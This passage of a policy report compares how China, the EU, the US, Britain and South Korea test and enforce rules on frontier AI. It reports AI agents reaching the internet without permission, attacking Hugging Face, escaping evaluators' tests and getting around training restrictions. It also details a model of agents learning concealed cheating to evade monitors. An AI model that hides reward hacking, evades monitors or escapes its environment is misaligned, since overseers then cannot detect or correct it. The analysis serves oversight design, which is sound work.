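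A 10% failure rate is less serious than it sounds, because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers and the standard applies the pass rate to the model's output before any further processing. A filter may then catch many of the failures before a user sees them. The result therefore measures the model itself and is only a weak indication of how well the finished product works.

The third test stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse sensitive questions. It must include at least 20 questions on each of several subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as gender and health. A chatbot that refused to discuss politics at all would fail, but answers that break the political rules count against it in the first test.

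The standard also covers training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". Human reviewers then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

Officials have the company's test questions, so they can ask them again and compare the results with its report. They can also ask new questions, which is a better check on a company that has trained its model to answer its own list. Suppose a company reports that 97% of answers were acceptable, and officials find that 92% are acceptable on 1,000 new questions. Both results pass, but if the company's figure were right, officials would expect about 30 unacceptable answers, give or take 11, instead of the 80 they got. Either the officials' questions were harder or the company's were too easy, and officials would have good reason to find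 out which. The CAC does not publish its questions or results, so outsiders cannot tell how often it makes this comparison.

### What 1,000 questions can reveal

A sample of 1,000 is large enough to measure common faults. A model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time has about a 3% chance of reaching the 90% mark, while one that does so 92% of the time has about a 99% chance.

Rare faults are much harder to find. If a fault appears in a proportion *p* of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent questions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that appears once in 10,000 answers, that chance is 9.5% with 1,000 questions and 18% with the whole bank of 2,000. Testers would need about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance.

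The formula assumes that the questions are independent and resemble those users ask. Ten versions of one question reveal less than ten different questions, so the true chance may be lower. But a well-chosen question can expose a fault far more often than ordinary use would, so specialists who look for weaknesses usually concentrate on a few promising lines of attack.

An overall pass rate can also hide a serious failure in one area. The standard requires only 20 questions for some risks, or 1% of a bank of 2,000, so about ten would appear in a random sample of 1,000. A model could fail all ten and lose just one percentage point. If the government added biological weapons as a 32nd risk with the same 20-question minimum, a model that helped with them every time could still pass. The standard would need a separate limit for that risk, probably zero failures in a much larger set of questions.

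Sampling of this kind therefore suits faults that are fairly common and do limited harm each time, such as insults, discriminatory answers and needless refusals. It does not suit failures that would be disastrous even once, or models that behave differently when they detect a test. It also can't show what an AI agent will do over several hours of work with internet access, because the test covers only answers to questions.

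### Corrections after release

Before release, officials have a strong way to get a model corrected, because the company cannot launch it until it passes. After release, the interim measures let authorities order a provider to correct a violation by a deadline, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious (Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*).

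朱 and 吕 describe a company that added a question-and-answer feature to its product using another developer's filed model and assumed that the developer's filing was enough. During an inspection, the local cyberspace office decided that the company was itself offering a generative AI service to the public and had to complete its own filing or registration and correct the violation. 朱 and 吕 do not name the company or say how long the correction took.

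App stores also remove products. On 31 July 2023, a leading store took down nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services (解 and 赵, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*). The operator told developers that their apps lacked the permits they needed in China. The store relied on earlier rules for synthetic content, because the interim measures did not take effect until two weeks later. The removal quickly cut off new downloads, though apps already installed might still work.

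In April 2026, the CAC began its largest operation so far, a campaign against misuse of AI applications. Failure to file or register was one of its main targets. By July the CAC had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, and removed more than six million pieces of illegal content. These figures do not show how many products were suspended, how many were only corrected, or whether anyone tested them again.

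All these cases concern missing paperwork or prohibited content. None involves officials withdrawing a filed model because they found a dangerous ability in it.

Updates are another weak point, because the standard calls for companies to repeat their own assessment after important changes to a model but does not require officials to repeat theirs. The CAC's notice for September and October recorded a change to just one existing filing, although developers update their models often. Shanghai's six monitoring rounds may catch some faults that updates introduce, but with so many services on the market, they can cover only a small part of what users see.

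### Have severe risks entered the tests?

The filing tests focus on the content a model produces. The standard does not include loss of control among its 31 risks, and it does not name hacking or help with biological or chemical weapons. Officials could treat some of these as threats to national security or as "other content prohibited by laws", but companies do not have to include test questions about them. CSET described the 2024 draft as mainly concerned with content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also noted that some of the risks listed in an earlier version are recognised internationally, while others are specific to China's censored internet.

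Some of the standard's ordinary security measures matter for severe risks. Developers must regularly check for backdoors, audit the software they build on and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users. The suggested way to verify most of these measures is to read the company's records.

Severe risks have received more attention in China outside the filing system. In September 2025 the committee behind the standard and the national computer emergency response centre published *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance and sets no pass mark. That year the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published tests of hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. In February 2025 China also gained a counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the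 China AI Safety and Development Association, which links existing research bodies. The Guangzhou guide gives neither the laboratory nor the association a role in approving a service, and the standard in force does not make tests for severe risks a condition of release.

The exemption for work not offered to the public leaves another gap. The research prototype that attacked Hugging Face was an internal model, and a Chinese equivalent would not need a filing. General cybersecurity law would still apply to such an attack, but officials would have had no reason to examine the model before the attack.

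### Censorship and safety in one system

Supporters of the Chinese approach can point out that it solves a problem other governments still have, because officials get access to a public service before release, can see it without its filter, and can keep it off the market until the company fixes what they found. Bit Wise suggests that a licensing system could become a powerful tool for governing frontier risks. The steady growth in filings suggests that the process has not stopped companies from launching products. In August 2024, the head of the CAC promised to make the process simpler and cheaper.

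Critics object first that the tests enforce political censorship as well as safety. The same power that could block a model that helps with bioweapons now blocks one that gives the wrong answer about Chinese politics, and a company cannot separate the two. Officials who use the filing system to control political speech also have little reason to publish its criteria or results. The government lists the services that passed but not those that failed, and the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed said the procedure was poorly formalised and constantly changing. A company may therefore not know why it is still waiting for approval, and outsiders cannot judge whether the officials' tests are any good.

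CSET cautions that the stricter parts of the standard may be hard to enforce because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was already struggling with the number of filings and was considering thoroughly reviewing only high-risk models. There were 190 filed services that August, less than a sixth of the number in October 2026. A lighter process for harmless apps would free testers to work on the most capable models, provided the government defined "high-risk" by what a model can do as well as how many people it might influence.

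That could happen through a wider law. In July 2026 the government's planning agency said it would speed up work on a national AI law, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

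## What the cases share and where they differ

Of the six government arrangements, only China's requires a check before release, and only the European Union's carries a fine large enough to matter to a frontier developer.

| | United Kingdom | United States (federal) | California, New York, Illinois | European Union | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | Nothing | Nothing to the testers | Safety framework, transparency report, critical incidents | Safety framework, model report, serious incidents | Safety results, if a model meets three conditions | Safety assessment, test questions, blocked keywords |
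| Who checks | AISI | CAISI, NSA | California: emergency office, incidents only. New York: new state office. Illinois: private auditors from 2028 | AI Office, with outside experts | Science ministry | Provincial offices, then the CAC |
| Power to compel access | None | Not to models; the FTC can demand records | Not to models; California's attorney general can demand records | Yes, up to the weights | Documents and premises; unclear for models | Yes, as a condition of filing |
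| Check before release | By agreement | By agreement | No | Company files a report but needs no approval | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | None | None | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the others | 2 to 15 days | 24 hours (draft) | None in the filing rules |
| Possible orders | None | Export licence requirement; FTC order against deceptive claims | Court order under general laws | Fix, restrict, withdraw or recall; interim measures | Stop or correct a violation; suspend a service | Refuse a filing; correct a violation; suspend a service |
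| Maximum penalty | None | None for refusing a test | $1 million per violation in California; $3 million for repeat violations in the others | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $21,000) | No fixed sum in the filing rules |
| Use by early December 2026 | No powers to use | One licence order, in June | No known fine; California has sued OpenAI under other laws | Information requests only | None known | Routine |

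The laws are most alike in what companies should write down. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine American, European and voluntary frameworks. Under all nine, developers are expected to assess and reduce risks, and to keep and publish a safety framework.

There is much less agreement about outside checks. New York's legislators dropped mandatory outside evaluations from their bill after fierce opposition. California's legislators added them to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed them. Illinois kept a yearly audit, and companies there will have to publish redacted results, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

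The laws also cover different models. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above California's computing threshold in May 2026, and about fifteen more that exceeded only the EU's lower threshold. The real numbers are probably higher, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they use.

### Where each chain breaks

In the Cruise case, the process failed at the reporting stage because the company's report left out the dragging, though a recording made up for the omission. It failed at the same stage after the Hugging Face breach because California officials concluded that OpenAI did not owe them a report. South Korea may have this second problem on a larger scale, since it has apparently not identified any model that meets its three conditions.

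The check was the weakest part of the process for Anthropic's risk report, because METR's October reviewers had no logs or tests of their own to compare with the company's account. California law has the same weakness because it doesn't require anyone to test the models. Chinese officials do test models, but mostly for forbidden content, so a model with a dangerous ability could pass.

In the American federal case, the weak point is the connection between findings and orders. Commerce issued an order without publishing a finding, and the August testing programme has no published consequence for a bad result. Britain has detailed findings but no power to issue orders. The EU has the first four links on paper, but nobody is required to retest a repaired model.

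Failures early in the oversight process are harder to notice than later ones. It is public knowledge that AISI cannot order a company to fix a model, but people outside the companies do not know how many incidents have gone unreported to California.

Strengthening one step also helps less than it might seem. Suppose each of the five steps works four times out of five and failures are independent. Only about 33% of problems would then get from a report to a proven repair, and making one step perfect would raise that to 41%. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, Qiao and colleagues similarly give a country the top grade for handling incidents only if reporting, information exchange and response are connected.

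### The maximum fine for one imagined company

Consider a developer with a yearly turnover of $40 billion that commits a single violation in each place.

| Place | Maximum fine | Share of yearly turnover | Time the company needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $1.2 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.0075% | 39 minutes |
| California | $1 million | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
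| South Korea | about $21,000 | 0.00005% | 17 seconds |

A first violation in Illinois costs at most $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York sets the same maximum for a first violation. California's attorney general would have to prove 1,200 violations to reach the European maximum.

Suppose the company could save $50 million by postponing a safeguard. A $1 million fine would not make the delay unprofitable even if the company were certain to get caught. The European maximum would make it unprofitable if the chance of a fine were above about 4%. But the Commission may impose much less than the maximum. It has to consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and what the company has promised to do about it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine (European Commission's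 *Article 101*). If the company expected a tenth of the maximum, the chance of a fine would have to exceed 42% to make the delay unprofitable.

An order to stop selling can cost more than any of these fines. If a quarter of the company's turnover came from the EU, 44 days off the market would cost it as much in lost revenue as the maximum fine. If 1% came from South Korea, it would lose about $1.1 million in revenue for each day it was suspended there, roughly 50 times the Korean fine. South Korea's power to suspend a service is a much more serious threat than its fine, if officials are willing to use it.

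### What a capable body needs

The failures in these cases suggest seven requirements:

1. Access it can compel. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach could not run the main prototype. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) recommends that regulators guarantee access for researchers and public bodies.
2. Evidence the company does not control. A camera recording exposed Cruise's omission, and a school district reported that Waymo's repair had failed. Employees can also supply such evidence, but New York's legislators removed whistleblower protections from their bill before it became law, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.
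3. Reports of near misses. OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Australia may require companies to report such behaviour. After an OpenAI agent breached its Medicare portal, a government review recommended considering compulsory reports of misaligned behaviour, and the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November (Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026)).
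4. Skilled staff and secure facilities. AISI had some of the best testers in any government, and agents still got out of its tests and targeted real people. The EU has promised to fund its own evaluation capacity by 2027, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).
5. Findings that trigger a set response. South Korea's ministry appears to have no duty to answer its own safety institute. *The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes a rule for the EU under which credible evidence from a business that uses an AI system would oblige the authorities to evaluate it. They would then have to give a reasoned decision within a fixed period.
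6. Urgent powers with a right of reply. California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road at once and offered a hearing afterwards. Commerce acted against Anthropic just as abruptly, but its letter gave no details of the danger.
7. A check that the fix worked. On 20 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach, another OpenAI agent got around the network restrictions of its training environment, and the company paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months.

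Compulsory access is of little use without skilled staff and secure computers, and few governments can pay for enough of either. Singapore's institute has about A$11 million a year, according to the Australian research centre ADM+S, whereas OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* suggests that public institutes should do the riskiest and most sensitive audits and review the quality of private audits, with money from both taxes and industry fees.

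In the EU, a developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before a fine, but the procedural regulation sets no period for answering an urgent interim measure, which could do more damage than a fine. A fair rule could let the measure take effect immediately, require written reasons on the same day and a hearing within a week, and make the measure lapse unless the Commission renews it.

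### When a repair only hides the fault

Suppose an authority orders a company to stop its agents from cheating on their tasks. The company penalises any cheating its monitoring software detects during training, and three months later reports that the software finds very little. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) argues that the agents may have stopped cheating, or may have learned to cheat in ways the software misses. Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, compares the second possibility to pests developing resistance to a pesticide.

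In Hochberg's mathematical model, an agent receives a series of tasks, some of which it cannot do honestly. It can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that the task is impossible. Completing a task earns a reward of 1, and so does undetected cheating. Cheating has a small cost, *k*, and concealing it costs a further *c*. The monitor catches open cheating with probability *p* and concealed cheating with a lower probability, *q*. If the company withholds the reward whenever the monitor catches the agent, the average payoffs on an impossible task are:

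- open cheating: 1 − *p* − *k*
- concealed cheating: 1 − *q* − *k* − *c*
- giving up: 0

Concealed cheating is better for the cheater than open cheating if *p* − *q*, the reduction in the chance of detection, is greater than *c*, the burden of hiding. It is also better than giving up unless *q* is greater than 1 − *k* − *c*. When cheating and hiding are easy, the monitor therefore has to catch nearly all concealed cheating for the penalty to work.

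For example, suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 40% of concealed cheating, with *k* at 0.02 and *c* at 0.05. Open cheating yields 0.08 and concealed cheating 0.53, so training favours concealment. On 100 impossible tasks, the monitor would flag about 90 cases before the repair and 40 after, even though the agent cheated on all 100 both times. To remove the cheating, the monitor would have to catch more than 93% of the concealed cases.

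The penalty does work on tasks the agent is confident it can solve, because honest work brings more reward there. The Hugging Face breach fits this part of the argument. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. But Hochberg points out that the incident does not show that training against a monitor taught the agents to hide anything.

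A heavier penalty may not help, because it makes concealed cheating even more attractive compared with open cheating. It eliminates concealed cheating only if the monitor flags such cheating more often than honest work and the penalty is large enough. In one of Hochberg's examples, the penalty must be more than 8.7 times the reward.

Hochberg examines two other repairs. The company can fix the test so that cheating earns nothing even when undetected, which removes any advantage in hiding it. Or it can keep the penalty, reward the agent for truthfully reporting that a task is impossible, and check a sample of those reports. In simulations with a single neural network, the second repair often failed unless the reward for honest reports came before the penalty. OpenAI has said that its expanded grading will reward models for identifying broken tasks.

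#### Evidence from trained models

Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs of two fairly small language models. Training rewarded the models for code that passed a visible test and penalised them when a detector found signs of deception in their internal activity. The original researchers had hidden other tests from the models.

A low final score from the detector would look like success, but it was poor evidence that the code worked. In 75 of the 119 runs with a low score (63%), the code's pass rate on the visible test was more than 10 percentage points higher than its pass rate on all the tests. Hochberg then ran the same detector on the original, untrained model as it processed the finished text. This second check reduced the 119 runs to 67, and 33 of them still had a gap of more than 10 points.

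These runs do not show that penalties cause concealment. Gaps of more than 30 points appeared in 72% of runs without a penalty and 14% of those with the strongest penalty. A gap can also result from bad programming rather than deliberate cheating. Of nine earlier experiments, eight on language models and one on digital organisms, three found only concealment. In the other six, the outcome depended on conditions such as the monitor's accuracy or the length of training.

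The mathematical model assumes that the agent's behaviour follows its rewards and that each kind of cheating has a fixed chance of detection. Hochberg says nobody has yet tested whether these conditions apply to language model training. The model is best treated as a good reason to look for hidden faults after a repair, not as a prediction of how often they occur.

#### Before closing a corrective order

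An authority should first ask how the company made the repair. A filter or a stricter test environment does not change the model's weights, so it cannot by itself train the model to hide the behavior. If the order concerned the missing filter against power-station attacks, officials would need to confirm that it worked and was on in every version. If the company retrained the model with penalties, a lower count from the company's own monitor would not be enough to close the order.

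Hochberg proposes a second monitor that the company has never used for training or for choosing between versions of the model. If this monitor caught 80% of the concealed cheating in the earlier example, it would flag 80 of the 100 tasks, compared with 40 for the company's monitor. A gap that large would be a strong sign of hidden cheating, provided officials had first measured both monitors' error rates. Agreement between the monitors would be less informative, since both might miss the same behaviour or the model might recognise the test. Officials should therefore also check the work itself, for instance by running code against tests the model has never seen.

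Officials would need a large sample. If concealed cheating occurred on one task in 1,000 and the second monitor caught 80% of it, they would have to check about 3,750 tasks for a 95% chance of at least one flag. Concentrating on tasks that the model probably cannot solve should reduce that number.

Concealed cheating may be rare at first and spread as training continues, so an authority could close the order provisionally after one good result and repeat the test after the next major round of training. It could keep the order open whenever the evidence was inconclusive.

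Hochberg wants companies to tell an independent body which repair they made, whether it removed the cause or only penalised the behaviour, and whether an independent monitor confirmed the result. No existing body seems to have both the access and the mandate to receive such reports from every developer about every kind of incident. The European AI Office comes close because it has broad access to models and can reopen a case.

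### Should the tester also give the orders?

The AI Office both tests models and prepares enforcement. South Korea assigns these two jobs to separate bodies, and Britain has a body that tests models but none that handles enforcement.

The main argument for separation is that companies will tell a tester more if it cannot punish them. Araujo and colleagues found that good relations with leading companies had helped the British and American institutes get private access to models before release. If California's attorney general is right, OpenAI gave his investigators much less than it gave METR and Redwood Research. That supports the argument only weakly, because the two inquiries had different purposes.

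A separate tester can also admit mistakes more easily. If the AI Office tested a model, found no serious problem and later had to investigate an attack by that model, it would be judging its own work. An enforcer that had not run the original tests would have less reason to defend them.

A body that both checks reports and orders corrections can act quickly more easily. The people who find a fault can explain it directly to those who write the order, and the company knows that refusing to cooperate may be expensive. Under the AI Act, an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk gives the Commission grounds to ask for safeguards (European Commission's *Article 93*). A single body also needs only one team of specialists, which matters because so few people can do the work.

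Testers who depend on companies' goodwill may become reluctant to criticise them. Araujo and colleagues also report a concern that voluntary cooperation weakens support for regulation. An institute without its own founding statute is also easy to redirect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that a ministerial decision created AISI and that AISI's mandate shifted twice in 15 months.

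Formally separating testing from enforcement may not reassure companies. CAISI cannot issue orders, but it belongs to the same department as the bureau that restricted Fable 5. After June, a developer would be unwise to assume that CAISI won't share its findings. Clear rules about what the tester passes on probably matter more than which agency it belongs to.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a compromise in which safety institutes test models and a regulator could eventually decide whether to allow their release. If the results were unsatisfactory, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Australia may be moving towards something similar. Its institute works with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety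 science*. The regulator that the government announced in November would be able to penalise companies that did not allow independent evaluation.

This compromise looks better than either extreme for a country that can staff two bodies, as long as the law specifies when the institute must alert the regulator. The institute could keep minor weaknesses confidential while the company fixed them, but it would have to report any finding above a published severity level to the regulator within, say, 48 hours. The regulator would then have to send the institute a written decision by a fixed date. Companies might still hide their most serious problems from the institute, so the regulator would need its own power to demand access. A country with only a few qualified testers would do better to put them in one body and have someone outside it review the most serious decisions.
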